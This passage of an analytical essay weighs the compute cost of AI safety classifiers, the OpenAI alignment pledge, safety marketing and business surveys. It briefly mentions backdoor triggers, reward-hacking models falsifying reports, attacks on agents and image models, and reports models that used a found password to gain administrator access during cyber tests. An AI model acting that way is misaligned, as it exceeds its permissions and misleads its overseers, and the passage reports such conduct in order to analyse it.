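The researchers first had one classifier read the request and the answer together, which made the system harder to defeat but used 50% more compute than the previous classifiers. They then reduced compute to 27.8% of the previous classifiers' level by using a cascade of two classifiers, newer models and other engineering improvements. Updating the more compute-intensive classifier cut compute by a factor of three on its own, a larger reduction than the cascade added.

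In that cascade, the screening classifier used a third as much compute per input as the second classifier, but it processed all the traffic, while the second processed about a tenth. Screening therefore took about 77% of the total compute. Replacing the screening classifier with a probe removed almost all of that, and the share of traffic passed on to the second classifier fell from about 10% to 5.5%. Together these changes should cut compute by a factor of (1/3 + 0.10)/0.055, or about 8, which matches the reported fall from 27.8 to 3.5.

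The fall from 23.7% to 1% is so large that overhead almost certainly dropped a great deal, but the exact ratio is doubtful because the two figures are not quite comparable. The higher figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the lower one is for Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. The previous classifiers in the newer paper also differ somewhat from the original ones.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the original 0.38% to 0.05% with the new system, but those rates come from different samples. Cunningham and colleagues also give a rate of 0.073% for the previous classifiers on production traffic, and compared with that rate, the drop is about a third. Two of the intermediate versions refused fewer requests than the final one. Protection did improve, since testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and 13 in 695,000 on the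 previous one.

Overhead can vary widely between customers even when it averages 1%. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If half of a biology lab's requests went to a classifier with a 25% overhead, the overhead on the lab's traffic would be about 12.6%. If the developer charged all customers the same price per token, it would earn less from that lab than from a customer who never asks about biology.

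Some researchers measure time instead of compute. The safeguard that Wei and colleagues built checks every token of an answer before the user sees it. On a model with 8 billion parameters, it increased the time for a request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer from 19.32 seconds to 21.71, or by 12.4%. The safeguard has only about 16 million parameters, so it probably adds far less than 12% to the arithmetic. The delay still matters because customers dislike waiting and because it keeps the chip busy for longer, at least when the chip handles one request at a time, as it did in this test.

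### Guards that reason before they rule

OpenAI has been willing to use more compute for difficult judgements. An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to a safety policy, not from the policy itself, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, reads the written policy alongside the content and reasons about how the policy applies, so OpenAI can change the policy just by editing the text.

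OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of "total compute" in some recent launches, but doesn't define the total. If the total is the compute used to run the new product, including safety checks, the overhead is up to about 19%, fairly close to Anthropic's original 23.7%. If the total is all of OpenAI's compute, including research, the overhead on each request would be much higher, which seems unlikely.

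The 16% is also the top of a range, and it may well fall later. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a relatively large amount of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. For biology and self-harm, it uses small classifiers to pick out relevant content for Safety Reasoner to review. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the reasoning models it released for other companies to use. Reasoning seems to be worth the extra compute mainly when a risk is new or the policy changes often.

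| System | Published figure | Percentage of what | Likely overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% | The cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.7% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 3.5% | The previous classifiers' compute | About 0.8% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, on Opus 4.0 traffic | Roughly 1% | The guarded model's compute | Roughly 1% |
| Safety Reasoner | Up to 16% | "Total compute" in some launches | Up to 19%, if the total is the product's own compute |
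| ADTGuard | 12.4% | The time a request takes | Unknown, probably far lower |

Academic support for guardrails that reason is also mixed. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) present one that writes the best arguments that a prompt is harmless and that it is harmful, then compares them before classifying the prompt. They note that better accuracy has to justify the extra tokens.

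On prompts similar to those in its training data, the guard that reasoned before giving its verdict scored about 3 points higher on one test than a version that didn't, and about 1 point higher on two others. The score, F1, is out of 100 and penalises both missed harms and false alarms. The gain may not come from the reasoning, because the researchers also changed the training method. With ordinary training, the guard that reasoned did worse on all three tests than the one that didn't.

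### Checks on each step of an agent

An agent can change files, send messages and make payments, so a developer may want to check each action before it happens. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) trained a guard model with 4 billion parameters to do this. On two tests of agents under attack, the guard cut the attacks' average success rate by 77%, while the agent's success at ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. On a third test, AgentHarm, completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. A customer would probably mind losing a quarter of the agent's useful work far more than paying for the guard's compute.

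Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard adds to inference costs, and judging by the sizes of the models, it could add a lot. The agent in their tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, fewer than the guard's 4 billion. A guard that read everything the agent read would more than double the compute. If the agent were a frontier model many times larger, the same guard might add only a few percent.

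Long tasks can make the checks use much more compute, because the guard needs the earlier steps to judge the next one. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the guard rereads the whole record each time, it reads 1.275 million tokens over 50 steps, about 25 times the length of the full record. Developers can avoid most of this extra compute by caching, which means storing the results of earlier reading for reuse. A developer that uses agents heavily and caches badly could easily lose the compute it saved with a cascade.

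### Does more reasoning make a model safer?

A developer can also have the model reason about safety before it answers. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models on its safety policies so that they do this. This compute is hard to measure because the model reasons about safety and the customer's task in the same chain of thought. It may be the only safety compute that customers pay for directly, since developers that charge by the token usually charge for reasoning tokens too.

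In earlier experiments at OpenAI, models that reasoned for longer were harder to attack with text. But *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that altered images fooled one of OpenAI's models 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown.

Their explanation is that extra compute during use helps mainly when training has already made a model fairly robust. To test this, they told three image-reading models to ignore any text in the picture. They then measured how far an attacker was from getting the output they wanted, with a higher number meaning a safer model. After 100 attack steps, the instruction had raised the number from 13.5 to 21.2 for the most robust model but lowered it from 6.4 to 2.9 for the least robust.

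Similarly, one reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until McDonald and colleagues retrained the part that processes images. A developer that saves compute on safety training may therefore be unable to compensate later by having the model reason for longer.

### Is efficiency or growth winning?

Safety overhead has fallen sharply in the one case with good figures, but the number of requests has also risen. If a developer checks all its traffic and cuts the overhead from 23.7% to 1%, use must grow 23.7-fold before the checks use as much compute as they did originally. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. If use grew at that pace, it would take about 2.3 years to rise 23.7-fold, whereas Anthropic's researchers cut the overhead in one year. After that year, the checks would use about 17% of their original compute.

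Anthropic itself has grown much faster. Its annualised revenue rose about tenfold in 2025, to $9 billion, and had reportedly approached $45 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about 50 times its level at the end of 2024. If use grew in line with revenue, which is a rough assumption, safety compute at a 1% overhead would have been about twice its original level by May. On these figures, efficiency gains clearly outweighed growth in use at the end of 2025, but no longer did by the middle of 2026.

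This calculation probably overstates how much safety compute there was to begin with. Cunningham and colleagues write that the original system's overhead and refusals limited its use in real products. A developer that wouldn't run a check on all its traffic if it added 23.7% to compute use may accept one that adds 1%, so greater efficiency could raise its safety compute from zero to 1%. Developers may also use the saved compute to check for more kinds of harm or to monitor agents more closely.

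Even so, a safeguard with a 1% overhead adds little to chip demand. In the compute identity, s is now so small that nearly all the growth comes from U and c. On Anthropic's $2.4 billion bill for serving tokens in the same half-year, a 23.7% overhead would be about $570 million, which investors would notice, while a 1% overhead would be $24 million. As long as the overhead stays near 1%, safety compute will grow because people use more AI, but remain a very small part of the total.

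### The 20% pledge

Including research and training could change the answer, because Anthropic spends about four times as much on them as on serving customers. Devoting 1% of its research and training compute to safety would cost $97 million in half a year. No frontier developer appears to regularly publish the share of this compute that goes to safety, which would be hard to calculate because safety and capability training overlap.

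OpenAI came closest to committing to a figure. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged to give this work 20% of the compute it had secured to date over the next four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote at the time that the team had been struggling for compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20%.

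The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it was 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 20,000 chips, or about 1.2% of the 2025 figure. A pledge that grew with OpenAI's compute would have required 340,000 chips by the end of 2025. The compute OpenAI had "secured" may have included chips on order, which would make the original pledge somewhat larger.

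## How have AI developers presented safety as a reason to buy?

OpenAI's 20% pledge concerned research, and probably few customers picked a model because of it. When developers sell to businesses, they talk mostly about harms to the buyer, such as leaked data, wrong answers and lawsuits. Anthropic has done the most to present safety itself as a reason to buy, while OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have focused more on security, privacy and legal protection.

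### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it focused too much on commercial products and too little on safety, but the company they started also sells AI. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has defended this with the idea of a "race to the top". In his account, Anthropic adopts a safety practice before its rivals and shows that a developer can do so without losing business. Customers, employees and the public then ask the rivals why they haven't done the same, and the rivals copy it.

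The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Customers may have had little influence on these policies. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind's framework appeared days before a second summit in Seoul.

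The race can spread safety practices even if safety creates no demand, because rivals may adopt an inexpensive practice just to avoid criticism. Demand matters for expensive practices, since a developer that adopts one will fall behind its rivals unless customers reward it.

### What Anthropic tells customers

Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a sales sheet for businesses from the Claude 3.5 Sonnet period (probably late 2024), presents alignment research as a list of business problems. For example, Anthropic's researchers had shown that a model can behave normally until a particular phrase triggers hidden instructions. The company tells customers that this could lead to data breaches or sabotage. It also describes reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to judge it, and warns that such a model might manipulate reports to hide poor performance.

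Researchers study these failures largely because they could make far more powerful systems dangerous to everyone. In the sheet, Anthropic describes them as harming the customer, and promises "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". The sheet gives no figures for these benefits. It also leaves out biological and chemical weapons, although preventing catastrophic misuse is a large part of the Responsible Scaling Policy's purpose.

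Much of the sheet supports the claim that customers will switch to a safer developer. An executive at nCino, which makes software for banks, recalls that one of the company's first questions to AI providers was about their trust and security policies, and that Anthropic seemed ahead. He then says that the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had "blown our minds". A manager at GitLab praises Claude for both avoiding unsafe behaviour and writing accurate code. Neither statement shows whether safety or performance decided the purchase.

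Anthropic also makes the new-use claim, telling customers that it removes barriers to AI adoption in critical areas of their business. Its example is DoorDash, the delivery company, which built an AI contact centre in eight weeks. Anthropic credits Claude's handling of made-up answers, abusive language and malicious instructions with helping to halve development time. Faster development is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that DoorDash had been holding back because AI seemed unsafe. Anthropic doesn't ask customers to pay extra for safety anywhere in the sheet.

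Amodei made the argument more broadly in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), where he said the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "Businesses value trust and reliability". Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, described reliability as whether the model does "what you asked it to do". She said reliability shouldn't set one AI supplier apart from another, but currently does.

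Reliability in this sense is close to what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, and a model that obeyed a fraudster would pass Jensen's test. Businesses could therefore value trust and reliability highly but have no interest in protecting strangers. Kahn also attributes much of Claude's success with businesses to how well it writes code.

Amodei also told Kahn that companies selling to consumers tend to make money from users' attention through advertising, which rewards them for making products addictive. A company that sells to businesses avoids some of that pressure. If he is right, selling to businesses makes it easier for Anthropic to be safe, but that doesn't mean safety brings in business.

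### What Anthropic tells investors

On the cover pages of its S-1, Anthropic describes its corporate structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. This description is about how the company is run, not whether safety brings in customers.

Once an S-1 registration takes effect, US law lets people who bought the shares sue over a material misstatement or omission in it, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The regulator doesn't vouch for the document's accuracy, so much of the pressure to be accurate comes from the threat of lawsuits. Advertising law also forbids deceptive claims, but courts usually treat vague praise, such as the sales sheet's heading about "World-Class Research Teams", as something no reasonable buyer relies on.

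The threat of lawsuits mostly pushes companies to disclose more, because investors are far more likely to sue over a risk a company left out than over one it listed that never came about. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The S-1 is therefore good evidence of which dangers Anthropic thought serious enough to disclose, but weak evidence of how much business safety brings in, because a list of risks is little guide to why customers buy.

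Anthropic is much clearer about the importance of capability. According to Mills, Anthropic says its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. It adds that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. A company would not include this in its sales material, but a careful customer would learn more from it than from the promise of fewer PR crises.

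An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that as AI agents gain access to more systems, such failures can do more damage and make a company lose the trust of its business customers. He expects Anthropic to address the problem more fully than nearly all its competitors because it has built its brand around safety. On this view, a reputation for safety protects existing sales but also makes a failure more damaging to the company.

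Anthropic has to reassure customers that it takes safety seriously and investors that safety won't cost them too much, and these aims somewhat conflict. On the cover pages of its S-1, it warns investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects, and against its purpose of developing AI responsibly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the filing still tilts towards what investors want to hear, playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

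His best example concerns the pace of development. A few weeks before the filing, Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing work on the most advanced models, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The essay and the filing are compatible, since Amodei can want a general slowdown without wanting Anthropic to slow down alone. But a customer who had read only the essay might overestimate how willing Anthropic is to do so.

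Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing barely covers the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second document to cover them. The omission is unsurprising because an S-1 exists to inform investors. That purpose also means the legal pressure for honesty is strongest where investors could lose money. Harm to outsiders gets the same scrutiny only if it could hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost sales.

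### Security, privacy and legal cover

Anthropic's largest American rivals have usually made narrower promises. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, it advertised "enterprise-grade security and privacy" and promised not to train its models on customers' business data. The next month, Microsoft offered to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any damages. Google made a similar offer in October.

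Promises of security and privacy address worries that could keep a company from using AI at all, so they may well have brought in new use. Security keeps outsiders away from a customer's data, and privacy limits what the AI provider does with it. Neither has much to do with alignment, since a developer could fully deliver both and still sell a model that helps people build weapons.

Microsoft's offer involved safety features because it applied only to customers who used the filters built into its products. But a company might keep those filters on simply to preserve its legal protection. If it then used Copilot more, much of the increase would be due to the protection against lawsuits.

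Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has more recently argued that companies should control their own AI systems. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) quotes an essay in which he urges companies to turn their workflows and accumulated knowledge into AI systems that improve with use, test models privately against results that matter to the business, and treat the whole system as their own intellectual property. This pitch is about who keeps the value of a company's data, so it could appeal strongly even to a customer who has never worried about a dangerous model.

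### Nvidia's case for more compute

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, connects safety with compute more directly than any of the model developers. In an interview that Goldman Sachs published, probably in 2023, when some people were calling for a pause in AI development, he argued for moving as fast as possible because "safety requires technology". He compared AI with cars, which have become much safer as technology has advanced.

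Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that recent AI systems had become 100 times more capable, and that developers were putting the extra power into reasoning and self-correction (Ticong, 2025, *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*). According to Huang, models now break problems down, check whether they are certain, and do more research if they aren't.

When a model checks its own work while producing an answer, it raises c, the compute used for an average request in the compute identity. Customers who pay by the token usually pay for this checking and get a more accurate answer, so it is a plausible source of demand for chips. But the demand is for accuracy rather than safety, and a model that checks its own work is just as useful to someone writing malware.

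Huang's earlier argument is weaker. Safety does require technology, but developing all AI faster also brings dangerous capabilities sooner, so it improves safety only if safety methods advance faster than the dangers do. The comparison with cars doesn't settle this either, because airbags became universal only after the law required them.

One of his examples, RLHF, counts against a link between safety and chip sales. Developers use RLHF during training, and for InstructGPT it took very little compute. The Goldman Sachs article wrongly describes it as a model that sits around the main one, which would mean extra compute on every request.

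Huang also has a large commercial interest in the answer. According to The Star's *Nvidia's Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* (2026), Nvidia is investing $10 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to taking up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity from Nvidia. Nvidia gains when AI companies buy more chips, whether for safety or anything else. VCPost's *Jensen Huang Urges People to Stop Talking About AI's Potential Harms* (2026) reported in January that Huang believes putting more money into AI makes society safer. He may be right, but his commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence.

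### Moonshot gives up some hacking skill

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot made a product worse at one subject by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download the files needed to run and modify it. A developer can't recall those files or watch what people do with them, and a user can switch off a filter that runs alongside the model. Leaving dangerous skills out of the model is one of the few safeguards that can still work after an open release.

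Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the cuts to its hacking ability scored 90.5%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% and a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%.

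Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have made over Kimi K3. The cuts kept its model below DeepSeek's on this test, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The released model still scored about 2.4 times as high as its predecessor, so someone worried about cyberattacks would probably welcome the cuts but remain uneasy about the release.

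Moonshot did not lead with safety when it promoted the model. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes the launch post as mostly a list of benchmark gains, with one unusually frank section on the model's ability to write working exploits. Ordinary customers would have noticed the coding scores. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Weaker hacking skills mainly benefit people whose software someone else might attack, and most of them aren't Moonshot's customers.

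Politics explains the decision at least as well as demand does. The week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Moonshot can't have redone the training in a week, but it may have expected the rules. It was also under pressure from Washington, and the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot may also have been sincerely concerned about misuse.

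The pitches would create quite different kinds of demand, even if every statement in them were true:

| Who and when | Audience | Main promise or claim | Demand it would create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sales sheet, about late 2024 | Business customers | Fewer crises, less downtime, fewer fines | Switching and some new use |
| Amodei, December 2025 | Business readers | Safety work also produces trust and reliability | Mostly switching |
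| Anthropic's S-1, October 2026 | Investors | Success depends largely on having the best models | Switching and new use, driven by capability |
| OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, 2023 | Business customers | Security, privacy or legal cover | New use, but little of it due to alignment |
| Huang, about 2023 to January 2026 | Investors and the public | More technology and compute make AI safer | More compute per use |
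| Moonshot, October 2026 | Developers and the public | Less help for attackers | None that is obvious |

### Does believing in safety favour the business?

Ben Thompson, who analyses technology companies in his newsletter Stratechery, thinks safety strengthens Anthropic for reasons that have little to do with what customers want. He argues that rivals can copy a leading model quickly, often with models that anyone can download, so a developer that sells only access to its model may never recover its costs. In his view, the lasting profits go to whoever has the direct relationship with users, which gives Anthropic commercial reasons to move customers onto its own products, collect more of their data and avoid helping competitors.

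Thompson then points to policies that served those interests and that Anthropic explained as safety measures. With Fable 5, the first public model in the line that led to Fable 5.2, Anthropic began keeping all user data for 30 days. It also made the model less effective for people working on rival frontier models, without telling them. Anthropic said it feared speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later changed the policy so that an older model handles these requests and users know about the switch.

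Thompson thinks Anthropic sincerely believes that it alone takes the dangers of AI seriously enough, and that this belief lets it justify favouring its own business and challenging the US government. He calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that the company's safety policies keep turning out to be profitable. This sincerity worries him because people who are sure of their good intentions can excuse a great deal.

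But a policy can protect the public and make money at the same time, which is what people who hope for a negative alignment tax want. Telling the two motives apart requires cases where they conflict. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability, and so gave up sales for two months. Even this case is ambiguous, because Anthropic was short of chips and may have been unable to serve many more customers anyway.

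The hidden restriction is harder to defend. If the aim was to avoid helping less careful developers, an open restriction would achieve most of that, and Anthropic's change of policy suggests that secrecy wasn't essential. A business that relies on a model also needs to know when it is getting a worse answer. A measure taken in the name of safety therefore made the product less trustworthy, and Amodei says businesses value trustworthiness.

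Thompson also suggests that safety could raise sales even if no customer cares about it. He argues that Anthropic can offer researchers the chance to build extremely powerful AI while seeing themselves as the people who will handle its dangers responsibly. OpenAI lost many researchers to Anthropic, and Kahn reports that the mission helped Anthropic keep staff when Meta was reportedly offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Better researchers build better models, which customers then buy. If this effect is large, safety has raised demand for Anthropic's products by making them more capable. Much of Anthropic's gain would also be a loss for the companies those researchers left.

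### Are the warnings marketing?

A cruder criticism is that Anthropic warns about its models to advertise them, since calling a model too dangerous to release also implies to companies that it is very powerful. Thompson partly sympathizes with this view because Anthropic described Mythos Preview as too dangerous for the public, then released Fable, a version with safeguards, two months later. But he found Fable extremely impressive and accepts that a cautious release may have been justified.

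If the warnings do sell AI, they weaken the case that safety creates demand. A company that buys a model because it sounds dangerous wants its capability, or possibly a defence against attackers who will soon have the same capability, and may not care about the safeguards.

In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he meant that it exaggerated threats to win public support for rules that it could follow more easily than others could. Rules can keep competitors out, but the California law that Anthropic endorsed mainly requires developers of powerful models to disclose how they are trying to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI and Google can do that as easily as Anthropic can, so the law gives Anthropic little advantage over its main rivals.

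Huang also dislikes the tone of some warnings. When asked in March 2026 how Anthropic could have handled its dispute with the Pentagon better, he replied, "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). However, Anthropic repeats its warnings to investors, whom it would not want to scare. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company share the concern. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk, so the filing doesn't prove that Anthropic is sincere, but it does show that the company has kept to the same message where that message is least likely to help it.

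The best reply to the charge that talking about safety is marketing is that speaking out has hurt the company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's positions on safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The possible consequences include investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble getting visas for staff. Anthropic tells investors that it expects to keep speaking out anyway.

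Anthropic's safety warnings have already done it some harm. In June 2026, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Stan (2026) writes in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* that no AI company has had its warnings turned against it so brutally.

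Not all of these troubles come from the warnings. The Pentagon dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Nolan reports that, according to the S-1, the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The June order concerned a particular security problem. A company can also misjudge its marketing, so heavy losses don't prove that it never expected to gain. They do make it much less likely that the warnings were purely cynical, because a company that wanted only publicity would probably have softened its message by now.

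## Do businesses choose and pay for safer models?

Anthropic markets itself on safety and has grown very fast. Mowshowitz reports that its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $16.3 billion from the entire first half of the year. But Anthropic also sells popular coding models, so its growth alone proves little about whether businesses want safety.

### What Anthropic's revenue shows

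Over 80% of the third-quarter revenue, or more than $13.4 billion, came from model versions less than six months old. Customers move to new models quickly, and the most visible change between versions is usually in capability. A developer that spent six months on safety work without releasing anything would probably lose a lot of business to rivals that kept improving their models.

The figure doesn't rule out demand for safety, because choosing a developer and choosing one of its models are separate decisions. A bank might pick Anthropic for its data controls and then always use the newest Claude. A new version may also have better safeguards.

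Businesses upgrade models much more often than they change provider. In a survey of 150 technical leaders at startups and large companies, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider over the previous year, 23% had kept the same model and 11% had changed provider (Menlo Ventures, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, 2025). Menlo attributes these decisions to performance and doesn't mention safety.

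The slowdown in Anthropic's growth is a little more informative. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reported that the company expected revenue to more than double between the first and second quarters. Revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed mainly because Anthropic's models had become less impressive relative to the competition, since people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was very good. If customers came mainly for safety, a few disappointing models should have mattered less. However, he also mentions Fable's data-retention terms, and some people blame a seasonal dip.

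The Next Web attributes the earlier growth to Claude's coding ability and, more recently, to Mythos, the restricted model that found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws. Companies that want Mythos for defence are still paying for its ability to hack.

Another explanation is that customers find it hard to leave. PitchBook (2026) argues that Anthropic's advantage comes less from benchmark scores, where leads fade within a year or so, than from Claude Code's place in its customers' software pipelines and compliance processes. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly found that companies that had built guardrails and detailed instructions for AI agents around one model were reluctant to switch, because they would have to redo much of the work. Safety work can therefore help a developer keep its customers even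 if it did not help attract them.

### What buyers say they want

Surveys at least record buyers' reasons, but some of the best-known ones come from venture capital firms that have invested in AI developers. Menlo Ventures has a stake in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, where Wang and colleagues work, has a stake in OpenAI.

Menlo Ventures' *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* has the result most favorable to safety. It surveyed 600 US IT decision-makers at companies with at least 50 employees. When asked why they moved to a new model, 46% cited "security and safety considerations", 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. With 600 respondents, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the order could easily be different. A bigger problem is that the survey combines safety with security, so a respondent who cared only about leaked customer records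 would have chosen the same answer as one who worried about misaligned AI.

Menlo also attributes Anthropic's gains that year to some companies switching from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available.

The same survey has some evidence that safety could create new use of AI. Respondents said AI pilot projects failed because of implementation costs (26%), data privacy (21%), disappointing returns (18%) and made-up answers or similar errors (15%). Better privacy controls might have saved some of the projects that failed over privacy, but 21% is probably too high an estimate of that share because some would have failed for other reasons anyway.

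Menlo later surveyed about 500 US decision-makers. Based on that survey, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. It attributes the rise to coding, where it estimates that Anthropic has 54% of the market. Menlo gains when Anthropic looks successful, but it has no obvious reason to credit coding instead of safety.

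Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave much the same explanation as Menlo, an investor in Anthropic. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 senior executives at very large companies and attributed Anthropic's gains to its most advanced models and to coding. The two firms disagree much more about which company leads. Menlo puts OpenAI's share of spending at 27%, while Andreessen Horowitz puts it at about 56%. Each firm's survey ranks the company it invested in first, possibly because the samples differ. Menlo's estimate includes startups, many of which build coding tools on Claude, while Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only large companies.

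The largest recent survey, Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), covered 3,003 US managers in July 2026. Morning Consult sells access to business respondents, so it has less of a stake in which developer wins. At companies with 5,000 or more employees, 78% of respondents called accuracy and quality very important in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. Security, privacy and data handling came next at 75%, followed by legal, risk and compliance requirements at 73%. Only 52% called total cost very important.

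Morning Consult also asked about changes companies had already made. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI setup in the past year, 49% cited better quality as a major reason, 48% cited security, privacy or data governance, and 22% cited lower cost. These answers are more useful than general statements about importance because they are about real decisions. Still, most of the changes were probably additions, since 44% of the largest companies had added a platform and only 5% had reduced the number they used.

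Concern for security did not lead most companies to Anthropic, the developer best known for AI safety. Microsoft Copilot was approved or in use at 73% of the largest companies, and Claude at 20%. A company worried about its data may well prefer a supplier that already stores its email and documents.

Results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Futurum's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025), 51% of 876 decision-makers prioritised data handling and privacy controls, but only 17% prioritised a supplier's expertise in regulatory compliance. The latter figure is far below Morning Consult's 73% for compliance requirements, probably in part because a buyer can insist on compliance without needing the supplier to be an expert in it. Futurum sells research and marketing services to technology companies.

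Gartner's online poll *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority* let people choose only one factor other than cost. Of the 70 participants, 36% chose accuracy, 29% integration with existing systems, and 23% privacy and security. A poll this small is weak evidence, but participants had to say what they would put first. When people rate each factor separately, they can call almost all of them very important.

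| Survey | Who answered | Wording closest to safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, autumn 2024 | 600 US IT decision-makers | "Security and safety considerations" | 46%; price 44%, performance 42% |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2025 | 100 chief information officers | Security | Gained ground on accuracy |
| Futurum, June 2025 | 876 decision-makers | Data handling and privacy controls | 51%; AI expertise 52%, price 45% |
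| Morning Consult, July 2026 | 500 managers at the largest companies | Security, privacy and data handling | 75%; accuracy 78%, cost 52% |
| Gartner, undated | 70 online participants | Data privacy and security features | 23%; accuracy 36%, cost excluded |

Nearly all of this wording is about protecting the buyer. None of these surveys reports whether a company would pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, or one that pursues its users' goals more reliably. They are much stronger evidence of demand for security and privacy than of demand for alignment.

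### An entry requirement or a reason to choose?

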